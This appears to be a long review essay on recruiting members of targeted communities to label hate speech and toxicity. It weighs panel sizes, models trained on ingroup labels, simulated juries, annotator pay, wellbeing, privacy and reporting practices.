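Chance and colleagues defend their panels of six to nine people by claiming that small samples are enough to capture the relevant variation in a focused annotation task. They cite a 2022 review by Monique Hennink and Bonnie Kaiser of sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research. Saturation is the point at which new interviews stop raising new themes.

It takes far fewer annotators to hear every common view in a community than to measure how common each one is. If 30% of a community holds a certain view, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen members holds it is 1 − 0.7^6 = 88%. For a view held by 10%, the chance is 47%. Six people are a reasonable number for learning what kinds of disagreement exist, though they will miss many minority views. Six is too few to tell whether 30% or 60% of the community holds a view. The interviews included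 only two people for the n-word and two for the sexist slur, and a random pair has only a 51% chance of including someone with a view that 30% share.

Chance and colleagues originally aimed for 15 annotators per slur. With an alpha of 0.17, 15 people would have given a reliability of about 0.75, compared with 0.55 for six. The review on saturation doesn't justify the lower reliability, because it concerns a different kind of result.

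However, Chance and colleagues need far fewer people to support their main conclusion, that members of a community don't all see reclaimed slurs alike. If 95% of members agreed about each post, a panel of six would be unanimous at least 73% of the time and a panel of nine at least 63% of the time. The actual panels were unanimous about whether a slur was reclaimed at all on only 11–13% of posts. Slips and confusing questions explain some of that, but the gap is so wide that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse the finding. Chance and colleagues also say they did not seek a representative sample, so their data can support a claim that members disagree, but not an estimate of what share of Black or LGBTQ people would want a particular post removed.

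### Numbers for each purpose

A project that aims to find failures needs varied annotators more than precise estimates. Six to nine members who differ in age, region and subgroup have an 88–96% chance of including someone who recognises a usage that 30% of the community knows. They should look at as many texts as possible, and one label per text is enough for a first pass. A second and third member can then check the suspected errors. This gives developers a list of errors to fix, but not an estimate of how often the model makes them.

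Scoring a model means estimating that frequency, which takes more people. About 25 members labelling 1,000 harmless texts between them would reduce the error in the estimate to roughly 2.5 points under the assumptions above. With three labels per text, each person would label 120 texts. Three labels are reasonable when members agree well, for example on what a word means, but a contested question such as whether to report a post calls for nine to 20. Some communities are too small to supply 25 annotators. A team with three should calculate the model's error rate separately for each annotator and publish all three figures. If the model wrongly flags 40%, 45% and 60% of harmless posts according to the three annotators, readers can see that the model has a problem and that the size of the problem is uncertain.

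A comparison of two models should use the same texts and the same annotators for both. Differences in annotators' personal strictness then partly cancel out, though a panel that happens to be strict will still favour the stricter model. Ten labels from community members on each of 100 texts is a reasonable minimum if the models differ a lot and the score reflects the range of opinion. Detecting smaller differences can take many thousands of labels, and a pilot study is the only good way to estimate the number in advance.

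Estimating a community's opinion of a post requires a survey, so the number of annotators needed depends on the acceptable margin of error. About 100 people give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 400 give 5 points, but only if they are close to a random sample of the community. A hundred volunteers from organisations for AI researchers would give a fairly precise estimate of what AI researchers in that community think. Recruiting another 300 from the same mailing lists would not bring the estimate closer to what the rest of the community thinks.

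## Do models trained on community labels work better?

Models trained on community labels agree with community members more often than off-the-shelf moderation tools do. But in the one direct comparison, a model trained on labels from a pool that was half ingroup and half outgroup did almost exactly as well as one trained on community labels alone.

That comparison comes from *ModelCitizens*, a dataset in which ingroup and outgroup annotators labelled the same posts. Goyal and colleagues trained models on labels from separate pools of annotators, but they couldn't determine whether training on community labels worked better because the established test sets had no community labels.

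### What the two sides disagreed about

Suvarna and colleagues built the dataset in 2025 from 2,520 statements in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection. The statements concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers had GPT-4o write two Reddit-style threads around each statement, one hostile and one not. They discarded the threads that ingroup annotators found unrealistic, which left 4,302 statements in context and 6,822 posts in all.

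The study used 828 annotators recruited in the United States. Three ingroup and three outgroup annotators rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it was to the target group, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The outgroup annotators therefore judged harm to other people, which is harder than reporting their own reaction.

The ingroup and outgroup gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when only the ingroup finds a post toxic, and amplified harm when only the outgroup does. Amplified harm was more common for posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

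Much of the 27.5% could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. At that level, splitting each post's six annotators into two random groups of three would give different labels on roughly a quarter of posts. The imbalance between missed and amplified harm is better evidence that identity matters, because random groups would produce both about equally often.

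The ingroup trios also came from an uneven sample of each community. Of the Jewish annotators, 90% were men, and 93% of the women who labelled posts about women were Christian.

### Moderation tools scored against ingroup labels

Suvarna and colleagues set aside 669 posts for testing and used the ingroup labels as the reference. They trained Llama 3.1 on the ingroup labels for the remaining posts and called the resulting model LlamaCitizen. The table compares it with some of the other models they tested. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published scores, assuming that 40% of the test posts were toxic, as in the full collection.

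| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Toxic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 0.21 | 13% | 11% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% | 0.32 | 22% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, before training | 64.3% | 0.65 | 82% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 0.56 | 50% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 0.71 | 94% | 46% |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2% | 0.72 | 79% | 27% |

Labelling every post harmless would be correct about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective was. Perspective and OpenAI's tool missed most of the toxic posts. o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, caught nearly all of them but also flagged almost half of the harmless posts. Training on community labels seems to have helped Llama mainly by reducing false alarms.

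Suvarna and colleagues don't report how the tools scored against the outgroup's labels, so the low scores aren't enough to support their view that existing tools are out of step with the targeted groups. The outgroup called more posts toxic overall, so a tool that flags as little as Perspective might well have scored lower against their labels. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that Perspective is bad at detecting hate without slurs, which is also why it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in the 2025 audit that used ToxiGen. The researchers also set Perspective's threshold at 0.7, and it would have caught more with a lower one.

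Across the whole collection, the outgroup annotators' labels matched the ingroup's on 72.5% of posts. LlamaCitizen agreed with the ingroup slightly more often than three outgroup annotators did, and o4-mini slightly less often.

### Does it matter whose labels the model learned from?

Suvarna and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1: one on outgroup labels, one on ingroup labels, and one on the majority label from both groups combined. They scored each version against the ingroup labels. The number of correct posts can be calculated from the published percentages.

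| Training labels | Accuracy | Correct posts out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
| Outgroup | 72.3% | 484 |
| Both | 74.9% | 501 |
| Ingroup | 75.2% | 503 |

Training on outgroup labels alone produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points that LlamaCitizen gained. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task and the style of the posts, which the model could have learned from any careful annotators' labels.

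The ingroup version leads the outgroup version by 19 posts. If the two models classified 100 posts differently, chance would typically produce a gap of about ten, so a gap of 19 is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. The ingroup version leads the version trained on both groups' labels by two posts, which is no evidence of a difference. Suvarna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pooling the labels dilutes the ingroup's signal.

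The test also favours the ingroup version, because a model usually scores best against the kind of labels it was trained on. Scoring all three versions against the outgroup labels as well would show how much of its lead comes from this. If the ingroup version still scored higher, the ingroup labels would probably be of higher quality. If it scored lower, each version would simply have learned its own annotators' habits.

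Half of the annotators who produced the pooled labels belonged to the target group, which is unusual. In an ordinary project, most panels would include no member of a small group. The result supports having community members provide a good share of the training labels, but not discarding the rest.

### Machine-written posts

These scores don't measure how well LlamaCitizen would work on a real website. A language model wrote most of the original statements, and GPT-4o selected the ones it judged well formed and wrote the threads. Such posts contain little of the slang and misspelling that make real posts hard to read, so the dataset is a better test of stereotypes than of dialect or reclaimed slurs.

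Scores on the posts with threads deserve particular caution. LlamaCitizen reached 74.5% on them, and the best untrained models 65.2%. But LlamaCitizen had been trained on thousands of threads from the same source, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with GPT-4o's writing. For Perspective and OpenAI's tool, the researchers joined the thread and the statement into one text, so a harmless statement could get a high score because the thread was hostile.

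LlamaCitizen also did somewhat better than the original Llama on three other test sets. Its F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.74 on ToxiGen posts about groups it had not trained on, from 0.74 to 0.76 on a test of Facebook's moderation rules, and from 0.50 to 0.54 on a collection of comments with conversational context. The training helped on these sets, but we can't tell whether the community labels were responsible, because Suvarna and colleagues didn't test the outgroup version on them.

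### Predicting what the target group would say

A project can also train a model on every annotator's individual labels and have it predict the target group's view of each new post. This is appealing when community members are only a small part of the annotator pool, because the model can also learn from the other annotators' labels.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built such a system from two parts. The first identifies the groups a text could harm. The second uses the text and a description of an annotator to predict how offensive that person would find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4. The description includes demographics, such as race, age and politics, and survey answers, such as whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem. To estimate a group's view, the system predicts the ratings of the annotators who belong to that group.

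Fleisig and colleagues tested the system on the Toxicity dataset. In predicting the average rating by members of the target group, a model given only the text had a typical error of 0.76 points, and the system had 0.59. For individual members' ratings, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. They suggest using the predictions to find posts on which the target group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending those to human moderators. They don't report how often the system identifies such posts correctly, which a website would need to know.

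One weakness is that the system sometimes misidentifies the groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time. For about one comment in five, it named no right group and so would have predicted the opinion of the wrong people.

The system may also have learned to recognise individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both the training and test data, and fewer than 9% of the profiles belonged to more than one person. When Orlikowski and colleagues experimented with Llama 3, demographic profiles helped mainly when they were unique to one annotator. Fleisig and colleagues' system did worse with identification numbers, which seems to count against this explanation, but they suspect that their language model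 made poor use of numbers. It could still have recognised annotators from their written profiles.

If so, the system would be less accurate for community members who had never labelled anything. Even among people who had labelled data, its error was above 1.24 points for transgender annotators, compared with less than 0.66 for conservatives. A transgender community would have little reason to accept such predictions as its own view, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against using them instead of recruiting people.

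*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) reports better results with a model that needs to know only which group each annotator belongs to. The model has one component for each group of annotators and one for each target group, and combines the relevant one of each to make a prediction. A developer can decide how much weight to give each group's predicted label. In the main test, the labels that counted were those of Asian annotators for posts about Asian people, Black annotators for posts about Black people, and so on.

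Gupta and colleagues' model had an average F1 of 0.65 across four racial groups, compared with 0.55 for a simplified version of Fleisig and colleagues' approach and 0.49 for a model that ignored who the annotators were. When a program had to predict the target group, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45. Gupta and colleagues also found that training on each member's label, instead of one majority label per group, helped slightly. Their model still missed 47% of the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators considered toxic, and 30% of the posts about Black people that Black annotators considered toxic.

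### Choosing a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs the website choose whose view counts. A moderator fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for example four Black women, four Hispanic men and four people of any background. The system finds annotators in the training data who fit each seat, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with many different juries of the same composition and uses the median result.

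Much like a film recommendation service, the method learns a numerical profile of each annotator from their past ratings. It also learns profiles of the groups they belong to, then combines all of these with the text. Moderators can vary the jury's composition by topic, so that posts about women's rights get more women jurors. The method can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which could help people challenge the choice of jurors when a website has removed their posts.

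Gordon and colleagues used the same comments as Fleisig and colleagues, with ratings from 17,280 annotators. These were the average errors in predicting one person's rating:

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

The text-only model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12. The full model reduced this to 0.65, close to its error of 0.60 for White annotators. However, most of the overall improvement came from information about individual annotators. Gordon and colleagues didn't test whether group information helped beyond that. Orlikowski and colleagues did, in a 2023 experiment on a sample of the same data, and found that it made no significant difference.

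Moderators from Discord and Reddit also designed juries, and 16 of their answers were usable. They chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data would have supplied. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from those of a standard classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments where the decisions differed, compared with 37% on the others.

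The choice of jurors may not explain all of these changes, because the jury system and the standard classifier are different models. A fairer comparison would run the jury system twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original annotators. The changed decisions also aren't necessarily better, and Gordon and colleagues didn't ask members of the affected communities which decisions they preferred.

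A simulated jury is also limited by the data on the real people it simulates. In Orlikowski and colleagues' sample, 23 of 5,002 annotators were non-binary, which suggests about 80 in the full dataset. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments each. Giving non-binary people more seats on the jury increases the influence of those annotators but adds no information about what other non-binary people think.

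The method works better on some datasets than on others. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the Toxicity data, the collection on which Gordon and colleagues had demonstrated it. This may be because the annotator overlap between their training and test data was only 40% for that collection, compared with at least 85% for the other four. The system would then have had no past ratings from many of the people whose answers it had to predict.

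### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Some researchers conclude that better training methods can't make up for poor labels, and that the problem has to be fixed through the choice of annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of the HateXplain dataset, argues this. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained BERT in three ways and compared its accuracy on posts the annotators agreed on and posts they disagreed on.

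One version learned to predict the majority label. Another learned to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. The last had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, an approach from *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), and averaged those outputs for its prediction.

| | Majority label | Share of annotators | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
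| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The researchers tried only two fixes, although the study describes three that failed. The third, the majority-label version, is the ordinary method that needed fixing. The two actual fixes had little chance to succeed, because the scoring still used the majority's label as the reference for disputed posts.

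As with the disputed Arabic comments, a typical annotator matches a two-to-one majority only 67% of the time. The ordinary model's 58% is about nine points below that, so the 22-point drop is also less alarming than it looks.

With separate outputs, the model had much lower confidence when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones. A website could benefit by using this lower confidence to send disputed posts to human moderators, even though the model's decisions on those posts were no better.

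To show that the annotators weren't just careless, the researchers looked at the words each had highlighted as reasons for a label. On posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and others "offensive", people who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as people who chose the same one. This suggests that they noticed the same things but judged them differently. The evidence is weaker for posts with an obvious slur, because even a careless annotator would probably highlight it.

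The study recommends that people from the targeted communities label posts about those communities. It can't test this, because its dataset, HateXplain, has no information about who the annotators were. The dissenting annotator on a disputed post might have been the only Muslim on the panel, or someone with an unusually high tolerance for abuse. The researchers acknowledge that, with three anonymous annotators per post, they can't separate cultural differences from personal ones, or either from mistakes.

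They also recommend replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, and predict that annotators would then disagree less. ModelCitizens used both community members and a five-point scale, and its alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports HateXplain's agreement as 0.46. The posts and labels differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that the two changes together eliminate disagreement. A proper test would have community members and other people label the same HateXplain posts, with half of each group using the old labels and half using the scale.

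## How are community annotators recruited, paid and protected?

Projects that want labels from a marginalised community have to find members willing to read abuse, often aimed at people like themselves, for modest pay. Most recruit through crowdwork platforms, annotation companies, affinity groups or local organisations, each of which reaches a different part of the community.

### Where the annotators come from

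On a crowdwork platform such as Prolific, researchers can filter registered workers by race, gender or sexuality, but they can only reach people who already do crowdwork. Díaz and colleagues report that women make up over 60% of annotators in the United States, while men are the majority in most other countries. Many people do crowdwork because childcare, poor health or a disability keeps them at home. In the Global South, crowdworkers tend to be educated young men from the upper ranks of local society, so researchers who filter for a low-status group there may find only its most privileged members.

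Goyal and colleagues used a vendor to recruit their three annotator pools, which produced far more ratings than a volunteer group could supply. Researchers who recruit this way depend on the vendor's account of who the annotators are.

Affinity groups such as Queer in AI bring together people who share an identity and usually a profession. Chance and colleagues recruited through three such groups because they wanted annotators who understood AI research. They skipped training because they assumed these annotators already knew why careful labelling matters. Their panels therefore include few people who are affected by moderation but have never thought about how it works.

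Local organisations can supply people who know a community's conflicts in detail. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, hired 13 independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to build the XtremeSpeech dataset. Fact-checkers encounter extreme speech in their daily work, which makes them well informed but not typical of their communities.

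### How many people finish

Many people who sign up never label anything. Chance and colleagues received 54 sign-ups between October 2024 and April 2025. Five did not want to annotate, and eight more opted out when invited. Of the remaining 41 people, 21 finished. At that rate, the team would have needed about 116 sign-ups to reach its target of 15 people per slur. Even fewer people took part in interviews: seven of the 50 who had said they were willing.

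Dropout matters most when the people who leave differ from those who finish. Suppose half of a community finds a slur painful to read, and 30% of those people finish the task, compared with 60% of everyone else. Only a third of the final panel will find the slur painful, and the labels will make the community look more tolerant than it is. Chance and colleagues don't compare the people who finished with those who left, so readers can't tell whether dropout skewed the labels in this way.

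Fewer annotators dropped out of *The Uli Dataset*, the collection of gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Twenty activists and researchers started, and 16 stayed to the end. The team had assigned some posts to extra annotators in case people left.

### Pay

Chance and colleagues gave each annotator a $45 gift card for 100 posts, with six required questions per post. That works out to $13.50 an hour if each post takes two minutes, or $9 if it takes three. Annotators who gave an interview received another $15.

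The XtremeSpeech fact-checkers received €1.50 for each passage they found and labelled, and €1 for each one they labelled again. To earn €15 an hour, a fact-checker would have had to find and label ten passages an hour. At €1.50 each, the 20,297 passages cost about €30,000, not counting payments for second labels.

Ordinary crowdwork has often paid less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which does not protect crowdworkers because they are legally independent contractors. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys from before 2022 in which workers averaged between $1 and $5.50 an hour, and one in which only 4% earned more than $7.25. For every paid hour, workers also spent about 18 minutes on unpaid work such as searching for tasks.

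In one survey, 94% of crowdworkers said a client had rejected their work or not paid for it. Community annotators are particularly at risk because a client who checks quality by comparing each label with the majority label could refuse to pay the only person who recognised a coded insult.

### Labelling to someone else's categories

People can supply labels without any say in what the labels mean. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test of chatbot safety in ten African languages. Three paid native speakers labelled each request to the chatbot as safe or unsafe. The researchers had already chosen ten categories of risk, based on company policies, earlier research and meetings with two experts. A language model had written the requests.

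The native speakers had some influence, because they also judged whether the scenarios behind the requests were plausible and true to local life. More than half of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, so researchers and community overlap more here than in many projects. Still, the annotators mainly applied other people's categories, whereas in several other projects they changed the texts, the questions or the categories.

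### Fact-checkers who chose the texts

Researchers often find posts by searching for offensive words, which misses most of the abuse they don't already know about. The XtremeSpeech fact-checkers chose passages themselves from the sites and messaging groups they considered relevant. A keyword search would probably have missed one Kenyan post, which said that certain "horrible things" happen only in Luo Nyanza. The post contains no slur, but it blames the Luo, an ethnic group, and could be read as justifying retaliation.

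The fact-checkers labelled each passage as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. The researchers adapted the definitions of these categories from earlier academic work, but the Kenyan annotators changed the list of target groups. They had disagreed about whether attacks on the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups that held political power, counted as attacks on minorities. One annotator thought they did, because political disputes often set these groups against everyone else. The other thought the groups were too large and influential to be called minorities.

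After discussion, they agreed with the researchers on a new label, "large ethnic group", and the team had all the potentially affected passages relabelled. This was the most common target label in the Kenyan data, at 45% of the targets recorded. Without it, the dataset would have recorded attacks on some of the country's most powerful groups as attacks on minorities or indigenous peoples.

Maronikolakis and colleagues selected fact-checkers as annotators for their independence and local knowledge, and did not require them to belong to the groups under attack, so the phrase "affected communities" in the paper's title describes them only loosely. Both Kenyan annotators were men, for instance, though some of the passages attacked women. The team also left out harmless text to limit the annotators' workload, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a model flags ordinary posts, which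 is the error that many communities complain about.

### Activists who split a question

The Uli project set out to build a browser tool that hides abusive tweets from its user. Before defining abuse, the team held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 activists and researchers. They did not mind if the tool hid too much, since it would affect only what its user saw. They also wanted it to catch posts that platforms' rules allow. The team therefore adopted a broader definition of abuse. Activists also supplied slurs to search for, and some suggested treating Indian English as a distinct language.

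Once labelling began, the annotators worked in pairs on 100 posts at a time and discussed their disagreements. They found that they had been imagining different recipients, so the team split the question "Is this gendered abuse?" in two. One version asked about a post aimed at a person of a marginalised gender, and the other about a post aimed at someone else. A sexist generalisation is gendered abuse in both cases, while a general insult might count only in the first. The slur studies dealt with a similar problem by specifying the author.

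The final instructions, as printed in the paper, seem to attach each explanation to the wrong question. If the annotators worked from that wording, some may have swapped their two answers. Anyone who uses the labels should check this first.

### Annotators who simplified the labels

In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) observed six people labelling posts for hostility towards autistic people. Four were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and conditions such as ADHD, but Rizvi does not say how many were autistic.

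At first the annotators could label a sentence implicitly ableist, explicitly ableist or not ableist. (Ableism is prejudice against disabled people.) Agreement was −0.3, which is worse than chance. The annotators asked for finer categories, including one for unrelated sentences, and later versions also separated general ableism from hostility to autistic people. After a session of labelling sentences together, they instead proposed just two labels, anti-autistic or not. Agreement was highest with two labels and lowest when annotators compared pairs of sentences, which also took twice as long.

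Rizvi converted all the scores to two categories before comparing them, so the improvement isn't simply due to having fewer options. But the annotators had spent several rounds discussing their disagreements, and each round used new sentences. Practice, persuasion or easier sentences could explain part of the improvement.

The discussions changed some opinions. After talking about the idea of a normal brain, the annotators relabelled a sentence describing "atypical" responses in autistic children from implicitly to explicitly ableist. They also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" when other people were present. Agreement reached through discussion may therefore partly reflect reluctance to dismiss a harm in front of others.

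Another problem with the two-label scheme is that it counts sentences that need more context as "not anti-autistic". A model that flags one of them will be marked wrong, even though the annotators couldn't tell what the writer meant. More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context. In a later dataset, AUTALIC, Rizvi showed annotators the sentences around each one they had to label.

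### Asking before collecting anything

Two organisers of MultiPRIDE, the competition on reclaimed slurs, want communities to take part before researchers collect any texts. In *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues propose starting with small focus groups, in which members discuss how they use and hear certain words. A larger survey then tests whether other members agree. Researchers use the answers to decide where to look for texts, how to word the labels and whom to recruit as annotators.

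FATA is still a proposal, so annotators have not yet changed anything through it. Its first full trial will be on reclaimed slurs in several languages. Ferrando and colleagues warn that researchers may recruit focus groups from their own social circles, and that multiple-choice surveys can oversimplify people's views.

Uli suggests that asking people first won't be enough. Its focus groups had said that it matters whom a post is aimed at, but the team's first guidelines still had a single question about gendered abuse. The problem became obvious only when people tried to label real posts. A project that follows FATA should therefore set aside some of its budget for changing the labels after a pilot.

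### Reading abuse of one's own group

*Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on people who review harmful content for AI companies, lists secondary trauma, burnout, changed beliefs and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects of such work. It describes the effects of exposure as less explored than low pay. According to *AURA* (2024), most of the research covers volunteers and crowdworkers, with little data on professionals.

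The experience that qualifies someone as a community annotator may also make the work more harmful to them. Díaz and colleagues note that people chosen because they have suffered online harassment may relive it while labelling. Arora and Prabhakar (2024), in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*, report that in the Uli focus groups, whose participants had not yet been asked to label abuse, fatigue was the most prominent reaction to hate speech, and people also described panic and anxiety.

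Annotation also exposes people to concentrated abuse. The Uli team chose tweets so that abuse would be more common than in its wider collection, and the XtremeSpeech annotators labelled only extreme speech. The workload can be heavy too. Uli planned to label 8,000 posts in each language, with three people labelling 1,600 of them and one person labelling each of the rest. This meant 11,200 sets of answers per language, or an average of 2,240 for each of the five Tamil annotators. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, limited its annotators to 50 items a day. At that pace, each Tamil annotator would have needed about 45 working days.

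The STEMTOX team also held daily 15-minute sessions on mental well-being. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure, giving annotators a clear way to opt out, providing mental health resources, and dividing difficult material among the team. Chance and colleagues gave annotators about two weeks to label 100 posts and encouraged breaks. Rizvi's annotators had access to university support services.

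These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence about which of them work. Dropout rates are hard to interpret, because people may stay for the money, and high dropout could mean either that the task was distressing or that people felt free to leave. A project could learn more by randomly giving some annotators a lower daily limit and asking everyone about distress each week.

Another way to protect annotators is to soften the text. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes an experiment with a system that modifies hate speech before moderators read it. This would be hard to use for community annotation, because members are often judging the exact wording. For example, softening a slur would hide how the writer spelled it, which can be a clue to malice.

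The way a project pays annotators can weaken their right to stop. Chance and colleagues let people withdraw at any time, but mention payment only for completed tasks. If that meant no pay for unfinished work, someone who stopped after 80 posts would have lost $45. Uli also let people leave at any time but paid by the post, so those who stopped lost only future earnings. Paying by the post rewards speed, though. An hourly rate would avoid both the lost pay and the incentive to rush.

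### Privacy and credit

Recruiting by identity creates a record of who is gay, transgender or disabled. In some places, people could lose their jobs or be in danger if they were exposed. Fear of exposure led many Tamil speakers to refuse to label homophobic comments for an earlier project.

*GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, made its background questions optional and did not require annotators to disclose their own experience of gender-based harm. Because each country's panel was small, the researchers report sensitive traits only for all annotators combined. Even without names, a reader who knows the team could easily recognise the only Muslim woman over 50 on a panel of six.

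Hiding who gave which label protects annotators, but it also prevents other researchers from studying how identity affects labels. A reasonable compromise is to publish individual labels with a code for each person and only the one trait that matters to the study.

*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that trains on each user's own device, so users don't have to hand over their messages to improve it. Experienced data collectors still had to build the original datasets, so annotators need separate protection.

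Credit can conflict with privacy. The Uli paper lists its annotators as co-authors, except for one who asked for anonymity. This is more credit than annotators usually get. The XtremeSpeech fact-checkers, for example, appear on a project website but not among the authors. But the Uli paper also describes its annotators as women or LGBTQ people, so naming them reveals something about each person's gender or sexuality. Each annotator should be able to choose whether to be named, knowing beforehand what the paper will say about the group.

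### False claims of membership

A well-paid task open only to one group gives outsiders a reason to falsely claim membership. This is a bigger problem for small groups. Suppose 1% of outsiders make a false claim. If the group makes up 13.4% of the people on a platform, about 6% of those who claim membership will be lying, compared with about 62% if the group makes up 0.6%.

False claims of group membership can make a real difference between groups look smaller. If 70% of members and 40% of outsiders consider a coded post harmful, but one in five annotators recruited as members is an outsider, the measured figure for members will be 64%. The projects described here don't estimate how often people falsely claim membership.

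Requiring annotators to prove that they belong to a group would be intrusive, and there is no good proof of sexuality. Researchers can ask about identity in a general survey before mentioning the task, so that people don't know which answer leads to paid work. A local organisation that knows its members can also vouch for them. A test of dialect or slang will catch some impostors, but it will also exclude people who belong to the group but don't know the words.

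### Is it legal to choose annotators by race or sexuality?

Whether a project can legally choose annotators by race depends on the country and the type of contract. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from choosing employees by race. It allows narrow exceptions for jobs that require a particular sex or religion, but none for race. Title VII does not cover independent contractors, but Section 1981, which dates from 1866, bars racial discrimination in making contracts and can apply to them. It is less clear how these laws apply to study participants who are paid with a gift card.

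European Union data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and researchers usually need explicit consent to use it. Teams should therefore take legal advice before advertising a paid task for one group. Choosing annotators for their fluency in a dialect instead may carry less legal risk.

### Token and extractive participation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They describe three forms of participation. In participation as work, people produce or improve data, often without consent, credit or pay. In participation as consultation, designers ask for opinions during a short project. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits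 both sides.

Their deeper objection concerns scale. A company may consult a community at the start, when doing so is cheap, and then sell the product in places where it has consulted nobody. The labels of six people in one city could determine what millions of strangers may post. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice at all while they depend on growing without extra cost.

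*Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s because it improved their office products, whether or not the workers who took part benefited. Community annotation could similarly give a platform a more accurate filter while the people who labelled the training data spend several hours reading slurs in return for a gift card. Díaz and colleagues pass on a related warning about "predatory inclusion", in which a project adds marginalised people to a dataset without considering how others will use it.

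One reply is that paid labelling can be honest work without being a partnership. Sloane and colleagues themselves recommend treating participation as work, with consent, compensation and a way to opt out. A research team with two years of funding can't promise a lasting relationship, but it can pay properly and avoid claiming that six annotators represent a community.

Another reply is that an intermediary can manage the imbalance of power between developers and communities. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies "brokers", who set up participation and mediate between the two. A broker could tell developers that a deadline is unreasonable, or explain to annotators what a company plans to do with their labels, but this only helps if the developers are willing to change their plans.

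*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these forms of participation to Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks public involvement by how much power it gives citizens. By that standard, Chance and colleagues' annotators had little power, since they answered fixed questions. The Kenyan fact-checkers had more, because they added a category. Uli comes closest to partnership, since activists shaped the definition and the labels were for a tool meant to help people like them. But none of these papers describes an agreement that lets annotators stop later uses of the data they helped create.

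### What to report about annotators

Readers can judge community labels only if they know how a project obtained them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks described in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle text. A language model extracted the details, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as often as two human readers matched each other.

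| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Whether the guidelines are available | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The true rates may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech did not report much more overall, and those that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than those that built datasets. In 2022 a major group of conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about annotation. Reporting had already been improving, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump afterwards.

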